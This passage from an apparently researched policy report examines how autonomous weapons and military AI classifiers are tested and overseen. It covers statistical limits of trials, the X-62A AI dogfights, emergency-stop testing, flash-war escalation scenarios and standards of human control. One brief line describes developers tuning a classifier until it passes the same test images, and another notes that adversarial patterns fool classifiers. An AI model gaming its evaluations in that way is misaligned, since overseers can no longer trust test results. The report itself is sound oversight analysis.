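Live firing alone cannot supply such numbers, because 30,000 firings at ten a week would take 58 years. But testers can answer some questions without ammunition. To find out whether a gun would wrongly select an airliner, they can leave it unloaded and have its computer classify ordinary air traffic. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmless tracks for each hostile one, a weapon with no limits on area or time needed a false-alarm rate of 0.005%. To show that rate, testers would need about 60,000 harmless tracks without a false alarm, and they could collect those tracks near a busy airport.

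But tracks from the same air route on the same day tend to resemble one another. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials:

**n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group of similar ones, and *ρ* measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 60,000 tracks come in groups of 300 and *ρ* is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 1,900 independent tracks, so the limit rises to about 0.15%, or 30 times the target.

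A larger problem is that a weapon may face situations in war that the trials left out. Suppose it has passed 30,000 independent trials, but 1% of the objects it meets in combat are of a kind nobody tested, and it gets half of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then at least 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% limit the trials seemed to establish. More trials of the same kind would not reveal these errors.

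### What simulation adds, and what its errors cost

A computer can simulate 30,000 engagements in far less time than a firing range needs to run 30. It can also test situations too dangerous to stage live, such as an airliner flying behind the target. But the results depend on how closely the simulation matches reality, which testers need live firings to check.

Suppose the weapon never fails in 30,000 simulated engagements, and the simulation correctly predicts the result of 30 live firings. By the same 3/*n* rule, the simulation could still be wrong in up to 10% of cases. The real failure rate could therefore be as high as about 10%, the same limit that 30 successful live firings would give without any simulation.

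That calculation is too harsh because it treats each firing as a single yes-or-no result. Engineers can compare the simulated and real flight paths, radar readings and miss distances at every moment, and many of these follow well-understood physics. A simulation that gets all of them right deserves more trust than one that only predicts hits. Its version of an enemy's tricks or a tired crew deserves less trust, because nobody has reliable equations for them.

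The US Navy relies heavily on one old ship to check its simulations against live tests. Since 2006 it has used the former destroyer Paul F. Foster, steered by remote control, to test self-defence weapons against targets at close range. Having no crew aboard avoids the kind of accident that killed an instructor on USS Antrim. The Navy uses data from the firings to validate its simulations of incoming missiles. According to GAO, the Navy has no clear plan for replacing what the ship does, and it only partly accepted a recommendation to decide on one. Without a replacement, the Navy would lose live tests and some of its grounds for trusting its simulations.

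### Why trained classifiers are harder to test

Testers cannot try every image that a classifier might meet. Even for small greyscale images, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) cites AI's sensitivity to inputs and operating conditions as a reason exhaustive testing is infeasible.

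Testers therefore rely on samples, which give assurance only for conditions similar to those tested. A weapon that works well in a forest in summer may not work well in the same forest after snow. Testers can record the conditions they covered, and commanders can restrict the weapon to those conditions, but someone still has to notice when conditions change.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the weapon will meet cases at random, but an enemy may look for cases that make it fail. Since 2013, researchers have shown that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. Some of these adversarial inputs also work as printed patterns on real objects. Suppose one random image in a billion contains such a pattern. A test with 30,000 random images would have about a 0.003% chance of including it, but an enemy who found it once could paint it on every truck.

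The better method is adversarial testing, in which a team searches for inputs that defeat the weapon. If the team finds none, that shows only that those testers found none with the time and software access they had. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) recommend establishing adversarial testing by 2027, because civilian development never had to anticipate battlefield conditions. Their institute, fortiss in Munich, has an interest in the recommendation because it offers to help with the work, but the gap in civilian development is real.

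Updates make reliability even harder to show. As Sofia and colleagues point out, militaries buy platforms over decades, while the AI models inside may change within hours. Retraining that makes a classifier better at recognising vehicles in snow may make it worse at recognising them in summer. Strictly, testers must restart the count of clean trials after each update. If they can simulate 1,000 engagements a day and the classifier changes every week, they can run only 7,000 trials on each version. Even if all of those are clean, they show only that the error rate is probably below about 0.04%.

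Rerunning the old tests will catch some of the damage. But if developers keep adjusting a classifier until it passes on the same images, passing becomes weaker and weaker evidence that it will classify new ones correctly. So testers need to keep some images that the developers never see.

### The X-62A flights

The best-known flight tests of combat software trained by machine learning involved no weapons. In the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, software agents flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

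The agents had trained in simulation. After the first flights in December 2022, a team member quoted by DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The team then started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to riskier ones. By the end, the two aircraft were passing nose to nose within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

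Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit to monitor it and switch between agents. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* states that they could disengage the AI independently and never had to during the dogfights. At the closest point they had about a second to act, so a pilot who waited for a visible error would often have been too late. Much of the safety therefore had to come from planning and automatic limits. The aircraft's safety trip system disconnects the experimental software if the flight goes outside set limits.

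The limits also made the programme faster. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems. The programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. Few safety offices would allow such frequent changes if the aircraft's safety depended on the learned software alone.

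The programme aimed to show that people could test such agents safely, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), and it did. The flights are much weaker evidence that the agents are reliable. Even if all 21 had used identical software and no pilot had needed to take over, they would show only that pilots would need to do so on fewer than about 13% of flights. The software kept changing, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Officials also declined to say how often the AI won.

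The method would transfer only partly to weapons. A separate system can enforce limits on altitude and distance because instruments can measure both. A similar system could therefore keep an armed drone inside its permitted area, but it could not correct a wrong choice of target there, because no instrument measures whether a truck is civilian.

### Testing the crew with the machine

DARPA also used live flights in L-29 training jets to study how far pilots trusted an agent to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Trust is useful to measure, but a high score is not always good. Testers need to know whether people trust the machine when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

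Testers can measure how well a crew catches the system's errors by planting some in a realistic exercise without warning the crew. They count how many the crew catches and how many attacks on real threats it wrongly vetoes. With about 100 planted errors, they could estimate the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. If the system naturally made one error in every 500 engagements, collecting 100 would take 50,000 engagements. Planting one in every 50 cuts that to 5,000, but crews may grow more suspicious than they would be in war. Testers therefore have to spread the errors over long, dull watches and use ordinary operators instead of specialists who know the system well.

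Testing the machine and crew separately can give misleading results. Suppose a weapon picks a wrong target 1% of the time, and half of these errors are obvious while the other half look convincing. The crew catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the convincing ones.

| | Machine's errors | Share the crew catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
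| After engineers remove the obvious errors | 0.5% | 10% | 0.45% |

The improved machine makes half as many errors, but the machine and crew together are barely safer. Combining the new machine's error rate with the crew's old catch rate would give an expected uncaught error rate of 0.25%. Crews need a new trial after an improvement too, even if the controls look the same.

### Testing the stop

The directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, and the department's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to disengage a system that misbehaves. There is no evidence that an emergency stop works until someone has used it, so testers have to trigger it in each state where someone might need it, including while the weapon is firing or a munition is in flight. They should also try it with the link jammed and the main computer frozen, because a stop command that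 runs through a frozen computer may have no effect.

A full test would run from the moment something goes wrong until the last round leaves the gun or the munition turns away. Timing only from the press of the switch would leave out the time people spend noticing the fault and finding someone with authority to act. The crew should not know that a fault is coming. An average would hide the slow cases that matter most. If 300 independent stops all finish within two seconds, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of stops under those conditions will do so.

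An independent stop can also make a very low accident rate easier to demonstrate. If fewer than 1% of attacks are wrong and fewer than 1% of stops fail, fewer than about 1 in 10,000 attacks will be both wrong and unstoppable. Testers could support that figure with about 300 attacks and 300 stops, all without a failure, instead of 30,000 trials of the whole weapon. But this works only if the two failures have separate causes. If the same jamming that confuses the weapon also blocks the stop command, the combined rate could be close to 1%. Tests that look for a shared cause are therefore the most valuable.

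### Human oversight in the buying rules

Programme offices have to ask for such tests before anyone can run them. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a faster process for buying software that it has had since 2020. Lugo and Davis, of Purdue University, traced an invented AI project and an ordinary software project through the pathway's planning phase. At each step they judged whether the official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what the project needed.

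The guidance covered cybersecurity and delivery in small modules well, but was weaker or silent on training data, what should trigger retraining, and what to do when a model's performance drifts. Controls for human oversight exist, but they are scattered across supplementary documents and missing from the core mechanisms that programme offices use. An office whose staff don't know about those documents can therefore complete the pathway's standard paperwork without planning how a person will supervise the system.

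The study examined documents and a hypothetical project, so it cannot show how often real offices omit oversight. Directive 3000.09 also applies to weapons whichever pathway the buyer uses. Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the existing pathway, which would put the controls where buyers already have to look.

### Fewer testers, faster approvals

The Pentagon office that independently checks operational testing has shrunk. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the operational test plans of major weapons and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, writing in a memo that some of its functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of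 Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025).

Reports of the size of the cut differ because some count staff and others count authorised posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the previous staff at 94 people. Senator Warren's office (2026), citing GAO, gives 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut and 30 after, while the number of weapon programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173. By those figures, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to almost six.

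GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Their office had just lost most of its posts, which may have influenced their views, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had failed as a result of the changes. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued to ensure adequate testing and independent evaluation.

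Fast-track programmes get the least oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the oversight list in February 2026. The others must still test under the directive, but the service that wants the weapon also judges whether the tests were good enough. GAO has asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track programmes.

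The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the update to the directive, gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and it calls for an AI test range. Some of the methods may be classified, so outsiders may be unable to judge how demanding they are.

Approval of counter-drone weapons is also speeding up. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September memo instructing reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. A joint task force will keep shared technical data and hazard assessments so that each service does not have to start its safety review from scratch. For systems that have already passed testing, the goal is to cut the time for one approval, the authority to operate, from months to days or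 weeks. Under a corrected version issued in November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

### How much speed is worth

Soldiers without a working defence can die while testers wait for a better one, as the attack on Tower 22 showed. Slow testing can also produce results too late to be useful. The Navy expects to have more than half of its Columbia-class submarines on contract by the time it finishes the first operational trials. Testing can be made faster without doing less of it. In December 2025, GAO found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing in repeated small rounds. It made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and making more use of detailed digital models, and reported that the Pentagon fully accepted seven.

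The argument against fielding weapons quickly is that faults are harder to find and fix once troops depend on a weapon. A software fault also appears in every copy. A record of the risk of inaction shows officials the harm that delay could do, but to weigh that harm against the benefit of a longer review, they also need a record of the faults the review would have caught.

Suppose a new drone defence would save two lives a month, but a hidden fault, if it exists, would kill 30 people over the weapon's service life. Another month of testing would have a 50% chance of finding the fault. Delaying deployment for that month would save lives on average only if the chance that the fault exists is above about 13%. The chance may be lower than that for a simple gun with a long record, but it could well be higher for a newly trained classifier.

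The answer also depends on where the weapon will be used. The new counter-drone policy covers bases and infrastructure inside the United States, where civilian aircraft are common and a drone overhead is often not attacking anyone. Delay is less dangerous there than it was in Jordan, and a wrong shot may do more harm. A military can also field the weapon early but limit it to a small area and require approval for each shot, then relax those limits as clean trials accumulate. Shared safety data and faster test tools would help with that, but cutting the number of people who check the results would not.

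## Autonomous systems reacting to one another

Trials can show how a weapon behaves against targets or a team imitating the enemy, but they can't include a rival country's real software, because the rival keeps it secret. The two countries' automated weapons may therefore interact for the first time in a crisis. Each may follow its rules and still help start a fight that neither government ordered.

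In the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 from its own side, and the F-16's pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. This happened the day after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Nobody died in the F-16 incident, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016). The pilot chose to fire, but a drone with orders to attack any radar that locked onto it would have done the same without a human decision.

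### The flash-war argument

*Flash war* is the term that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses for a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks too fast for people to step in. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

- Each side lets its weapons decide when to fire.
- Each side's weapons treat the other side's response as a new attack.
- The exchange outruns the commanders who could stop it.
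- No outside authority can stop both sides at once.

If all four conditions hold, one error can start an exchange that continues until the weapons run out of ammunition or targets. Delegating the decision to fire is not enough to cause such an exchange. If two rival ships each had a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, neither gun would trigger the other, because each would fire at incoming missiles and not at the other ship.

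*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a much larger version, in which leaders program "red lines" into fleets of drones to look tough, and border clashes grow into a war that kills almost everyone. That would require far more than the four premises, because someone or something would have to keep resupplying the drones and every government would have to fail to switch them off. Single-objective weapons with a few missiles each could start a short clash by themselves, but whether a war followed would depend mostly on what people did next.

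### Two patrol boats

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that an AI-powered weapon patrolling a border could mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. An invented example shows how that could escalate. Two uncrewed boats, A and B, patrol for rival countries and are two kilometres apart. Both follow three rules:

1. **Warn** any foreign boat within three kilometres.
2. **Fire if fired on.** After a hit or a near miss, fire one missile at the attacker.
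3. **Fire if a launch is detected.** Fire one missile at the boat that launched.

Each boat carries four missiles and takes one second to respond. A missile takes eight seconds to arrive.

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both boats broadcast warnings |
| 10 | Sunlight glints off B, and A's sensor reports a launch |
| 11 | A fires at B |
| 12 | B, which has detected A's launch, fires at A |
| 13 | A, which has detected B's launch, fires again |
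| 14–18 | The boats take turns until both have fired all their missiles |
| 19 | A's first missile hits B |

Only the first detection was false. B's sensor worked perfectly, so improving it would not have helped. Anyone reading A's log afterwards might take B's real launch at second 12 as proof that the launch at second 10 was real. All eight missiles were in the air seven seconds after the first shot, which left a supervisor almost no time to step in.

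The change that stops the exchange is to remove the third rule.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Both boats drop "fire if fired on" | No difference, because every missile is gone before the first hit |
| Both boats drop "fire if a launch is detected" | Nobody fires |
| Only A drops it | Nobody fires, because the false detection was A's |
| Only B drops it | A fires once; B fires back at second 20 if it still can |

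If the rule is removed, a boat that waits to be hit may never get to fire. That may be acceptable for an uncrewed boat, but hardly for a ship with 300 people aboard. The ship could instead fire automatically at the incoming missile and let a person decide whether to attack the launcher. But if the other side still had the third rule, its sensors might misidentify the interceptor launch as an attack.

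Making automatic return fire less frequent also helps. If each shot provokes *g* further shots on average, and *g* is below 1, the expected total from one mistaken shot is:

**N = 1 / (1 − g)**

In the example, *g* is 1, so the boats fire until they run out of missiles. If they answered only half of the launches they detected, one mistake would lead to two shots on average. If they answered nine in ten, it would lead to an average of ten, given enough missiles.

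Even rare false detections can matter. If each country had 100 boats and each boat reported one false launch every 10,000 hours, the combined fleets would report one about every two days.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

Evidence that automated systems can trigger one another usually comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Official investigators traced the fall to a fund manager's program that was selling E-Minis, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

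High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for about nine minutes, then began selling heavily. This raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold even faster. Like boat B, the program was responding correctly to a real reading, but its rule did not account for why the volume was rising.

Duffy (2010), speaking for the exchange's owner, CME, told the US Senate that the price of E-Minis fell 12.75 points in about half a second just before 2:45:28 p.m. in New York. The exchange's computer then automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices steadied and began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but by then the market was rising. The pause therefore helped without shutting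 down the program that investigators blamed.

CME Group (2010) credits the five-second pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short in future, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

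The cause of the 2010 flash crash is still in dispute. Scharre notes that outside researchers challenged the official account, and that in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. If manipulation did contribute, the comparison with war is more worrying, because an enemy might set off a rival's weapons on purpose.

The crash is good evidence that programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, faster than people can react. It is weaker evidence about weapons. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American research centre, argues that if a crash can happen in a tightly regulated market, a flash war could erupt even faster on a battlefield. But missiles and drones take time to arrive, while trading orders cross a market almost instantly. Weapons also run out, whereas traders can pass the same contracts back and forth indefinitely.

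War is also more dangerous because there is, in Scharre's words, "no arbiter to call 'time out'". Every E-Mini order goes through one exchange, whose computer can refuse all of them at once. Traders accept this as a condition of using the market, and regulators can punish those who break the rules. Two hostile militaries share no such computer, and neither would let an outsider switch off its weapons. If one side paused alone, the other could keep shooting at it. A missile strike also can't be undone afterward, the way an exchange can cancel a clearly mistaken trade.

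### The RAND wargame and later games

RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to study how autonomous weapons might affect a crisis, and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future in which China dominated East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had autonomous systems.

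Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the moves in the wargame. The United States and Japan held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the Americans. After that blockade failed, China used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship was lost. China also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed submarine, and China launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

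RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but the moves suggest that misunderstanding mattered at least as much. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, since nobody would die, but its opponents took the attacks far more seriously. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, described the first deaths as the turning point in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), saying it "was a different game after that". This looks less like the patrol boats' exchange than like an ordinary crisis in which machines made it harder for the sides to understand each other.

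The game is early evidence and cannot show how likely any of this is, because the results depended on who was playing and how they imagined future machines would behave. Designers can still use its finding, reported in the Sasakawa account, that escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines took the physical risks. The United States and Japan mostly worked this way, while China did the reverse. But the more cautious side also lost the initiative, so a government under pressure may not want to copy its approach.

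Later games have mostly tested questions other than how autonomous weapons interact. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution ran an exercise in which the United States and China both had large uncrewed fleets during a crisis in the South China Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that the participants thought new safety rules would be worth adopting even if China ignored them. This finding is expert opinion about the rules, some of which the exercise's convener had drafted.

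*Race Against AI Inside Red Horizon*, from the Davis Center, describes a crisis simulation in which players had 50 seconds to cancel an erroneous launch by switching off systems around the world one at a time. The organisers built that emergency into the scenario, so the simulation can train officials but does not show that such a launch is likely. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) had players fight small battles with autonomous vehicles to study how well the vehicles performed, not whether the vehicles would start a war. Games with AI models as the players, such as the one in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), are about leaders' choices, not weapons that fire automatically.

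### Reasons for doubt

Most automatic weapons in service are defensive and have a short range. Two ships ten kilometres apart, for example, could not hit each other with their Phalanx guns. The risk of two systems engaging each other is greater with weapons that travel. If a Harpy drone searched near a border, an air defence battery might switch on a radar to track it. The drone could then dive at the radar while the battery fired at the drone, with both weapons working as designed.

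Commanders can also switch weapons to a slower mode in a crisis. Some would, but players in RAND's wargame used their systems' autonomous settings to signal resolve. Fear of a surprise attack also discourages slowing down. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) argues that in naval missile warfare the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win, which gives a captain a reason to choose the faster mode in a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

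There is no documented case of two countries' automated weapons triggering each other. The record is short, though, because few such weapons have faced each other across a tense border in peacetime. During a war, such an exchange would be hard to distinguish from the rest of the fighting.

CNAS also notes that few major wars have begun by accident, although people have acted on false detections. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, bad weather and false radar returns led Americans to believe that North Vietnamese boats were attacking, and the United States escalated the war over an attack that apparently never happened. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve many more. A person can prevent escalation after a false warning, but only by doubting the system.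 That may be getting harder, because a missile warning in Korea would now pass through several automated stages before it reached anyone, according to *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026).

Autonomy could also make a crisis safer. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that it could lengthen as well as shorten the time countries have to decide. If the first loss is an uncrewed boat, a government has no deaths to avenge and can investigate before it responds. The RAND game only partly supports this, because the attacks on uncrewed craft still led to an attack on people.

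### Brakes between opponents

The patrol boat example suggests that limiting automatic return fire would help most, and a country can do this on its own. If both sides' sensors are equally reliable, a country that removes the third rule from its own boats prevents half of the exchanges that false detections would have started. Tom Shugart, who wrote the CNAS report, told Breaking Defense that the United States would probably give up little by declaring such safety rules, because it would likely program its uncrewed craft to follow them anyway.

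Outsiders cannot readily verify the firing rules inside an uncrewed craft, according to CNAS, which is a weakness of relying on such rules. An enemy that did learn them could exploit them, for instance by attacking first, knowing that the other boat would not fire until it was hit.

Geographic separation is easier to verify because each side can see where many of the other's craft are. CNAS recommends defining possible exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems. The time gained by moving craft apart depends on the firing rule. If the boats fired only after being hit, moving them from two kilometres apart to 100 would lengthen the gap before each reply from nine seconds to nearly seven minutes. If they fired on detecting a launch, the gap would stay at one second as long as their sensors could detect launches at that range. Exclusion zones would be most useful in waters that both countries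 claim, but they are also hardest to agree on there.

Even an agreement that fails to prevent a clash can make it less deadly. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border, and when their troops fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs instead of guns.

Agreed signals could clear up some misunderstandings before anyone fires. CNAS proposes shared radio frequencies, standard signals and a way to show that a country has lost control of a craft. Its proposal is modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which reduced collisions between American and Soviet warships but did not end them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests a similar agreement for military systems that use machine learning, to serve as a forum for sharing information about their deployment. Signals have to be hard to fake, or an attacker could broadcast "loss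 of control" to cover a deliberate strike.

A hotline is too slow to stop the patrol boats, which finish firing in seven seconds, but it could still keep two governments from ordering a larger attack an hour later. Scharre doubts that it would have helped in 1983, because the Americans would have denied a launch whether or not they had made one. A caller is more convincing when he gives something up, such as by offering to let the other side shoot down a stray drone. A hotline also requires the other side to answer. CNAS reported in 2024 that China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore military links and seemed to treat the links as a reward for good behaviour, which would leave them closed in the crises where they were most needed.

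## How much human control is enough

Rival governments can agree on signals and exclusion zones without agreeing on how much of an attack a person must decide. Legislators and treaty negotiators have to settle that issue, but they disagree about what to measure. Most proposed standards concern what people know and can do, but one concerns only how often weapons hit the wrong target.

### Four standards

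Most supporters of a treaty use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. Its core idea is that people must have enough knowledge, time and power to answer for an attack. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely by two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "system" includes the crew and its procedures as well as the machine. Checking for tracking requires considering what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether the crew and gun together would have held fire if an airliner had approached instead of a missile.

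Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to approve each shot. An autonomous gun with well-chosen limits could meet both conditions. A remote-controlled weapon could fail tracking if its operator accepted every target the software proposed.

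The US Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, the US government said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment without manual control, as long as they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. This flexibility suits a military with weapons as different as ship guns and deep-water mines, but it makes the standard hard to fail, because the department that wants the weapon also decides what level is appropriate.

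In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control is the wrong aim for more capable machines because it implies managing them in detail. They prefer command, which Australian military doctrine associates with responsibility, authority, accountability, decisions and leadership. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, acceptable risk and desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. The commander also assigns roles, sets constraints and monitors progress.

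Their criticism applies more to the popular idea of control than to tracking and tracing, which don't require detailed management. A bigger difficulty is that mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of a plan and change the plan when it stops serving that purpose. Hepworth and colleagues find that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A Phalanx gun cannot understand a purpose, so the ship's captain has to express it as settings. For a single-objective weapon, meaningful human command therefore consists mostly of setting constraints and monitoring the weapon.

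The remaining view is that rules should target outcomes. A regulator might allow at most one unintended engagement in 10,000 and let the military decide how to achieve that. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill known as the HALO Act, usefully defines an unintended engagement as one that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The term includes civilian harm beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow.

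The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. If they did, a rule that kept people in the loop could lead to more civilian deaths. Under the outcome standard, an approval step that catches no errors also doesn't count in a system's favor. But it takes tens of thousands of trials to demonstrate rates this low, and an enemy can change the rates overnight. Someone who thinks a person must answer for each death would also reject the standard, however low the rate.

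### One gun, switched on an hour earlier

Suppose the captain of a warship expects a missile attack at 2 p.m. The ship's display shows only an escort ship nearby. The captain blocks fire toward the escort, switches the close-in gun to automatic, and assigns an operator at the console who can override it. At 3 p.m. something matches the gun's target profile, and the gun destroys it.

The four standards agree if the object was a missile and the operator was following the air traffic, ready to switch the gun off. They disagree if the operator had wandered away at 2:10, or if the object was a rescue plane that had taken off at 2:40 without anyone telling the ship's crew.

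| Standard | Missile, operator watching | Missile, console empty | Rescue plane, operator watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Appropriate human judgment | Met | Met by the design; the crew's care is doubtful | Probably met |
| Meaningful human command | Met | Not met | Depends on how the captain arranged to get news |
| Outcomes | Met | Met | Not met this time; the long-run rate may be acceptable |

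During the hour when the console was empty, the gun hit the right target only by luck, because it would have fired at a plane too. It therefore did not meet the tracking condition, and no one was doing the monitoring that command requires. Judged by outcomes alone, the hour was a success. The American requirement applies first to the weapon's design, which still allowed someone to step in. The directive separately requires the people who use such weapons to take appropriate care, and the absent operator did not.

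In the rescue plane case, tracing holds because the captain understood the gun and knew who would have to answer for it, but tracking fails because nothing in the ship's arrangements responded to the plane's departure. A person can therefore be answerable for an attack that nobody adequately controlled. Under the American standard, the captain made a careful decision about when and where to use the gun, and a bad result does not prove that the decision was inappropriate.

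How much the hour matters depends on the traffic. If harmless aircraft that fit the profile arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* an hour, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is:

**1 − e^(−rt)**

On an empty sea, where one such aircraft passes every 1,000 hours on average, the chance that at least one appears while the gun is switched on for an hour is 0.1%. Near an air route, where one passes every two hours on average, the chance is about 39%. Switching the gun on for only ten minutes would reduce that to about 8%.

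The outcome standard also includes the risk of leaving the gun in manual mode. Suppose the chance of a missile attack in that hour is 5%, and manual mode makes a missile ten percentage points more likely to get through. Manual mode then adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance that a missile hits the ship. Assume also that a missile hit and a mistaken shot are equally harmful, that nobody stops a mistaken shot in automatic mode, and that manual mode prevents all of them. Automatic mode is then better on the empty sea and far worse near the air route. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a captain needs an estimate of local traffic to apply the standard.

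The case of the empty console is the harder test for the outcome standard, because a navy that counted only bad results would learn nothing from the empty console until an aircraft came. Counting near misses as well would remove much of this weakness. For weapons already in service, tracking is the most useful of these ideas, since an inspector can check it by asking a crew what would happen if a particular aircraft appeared.

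### The argument for exempting defensive weapons

American rules already treat guns like this one more leniently than other autonomous weapons, and few supporters of a treaty want to ban them. The argument for exempting them has four premises:

1. The weapon attacks objects, not people.
2. It operates in a bounded area.
3. A person supervises it and can stop it.
4. Waiting for approval would let attacks through and kill the people it protects.

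American policy exempts such weapons from a review by senior officials, but they still have to meet the ordinary requirements on design, testing and legal review. In the treaty debate, people use the same premises to argue more broadly that a ban should not cover these weapons.

All four premises hold well for a gun firing at a missile on the open sea. They hold less well when the weapon's surroundings, targets or mission change.

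| Premise | Near civilian air traffic | Against crewed aircraft | Software moved to an attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets are objects | True only of the intended targets | False in substance | Often false, because vehicles have crews |
| Area is bounded | True, but the area is not empty | True of a gun, weaker for long-range missiles | False if the drone searches widely |
| A person supervises | True, but perhaps with only seconds to judge | True, often with more time | False once the link fails |
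| Delay kills | True, but mistakes do too | Sometimes true | Rarely true |

A boundary protects people outside it but not an airliner inside it. The HALO Act partly addresses this. Weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms would lose their exemption if the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would then have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings.

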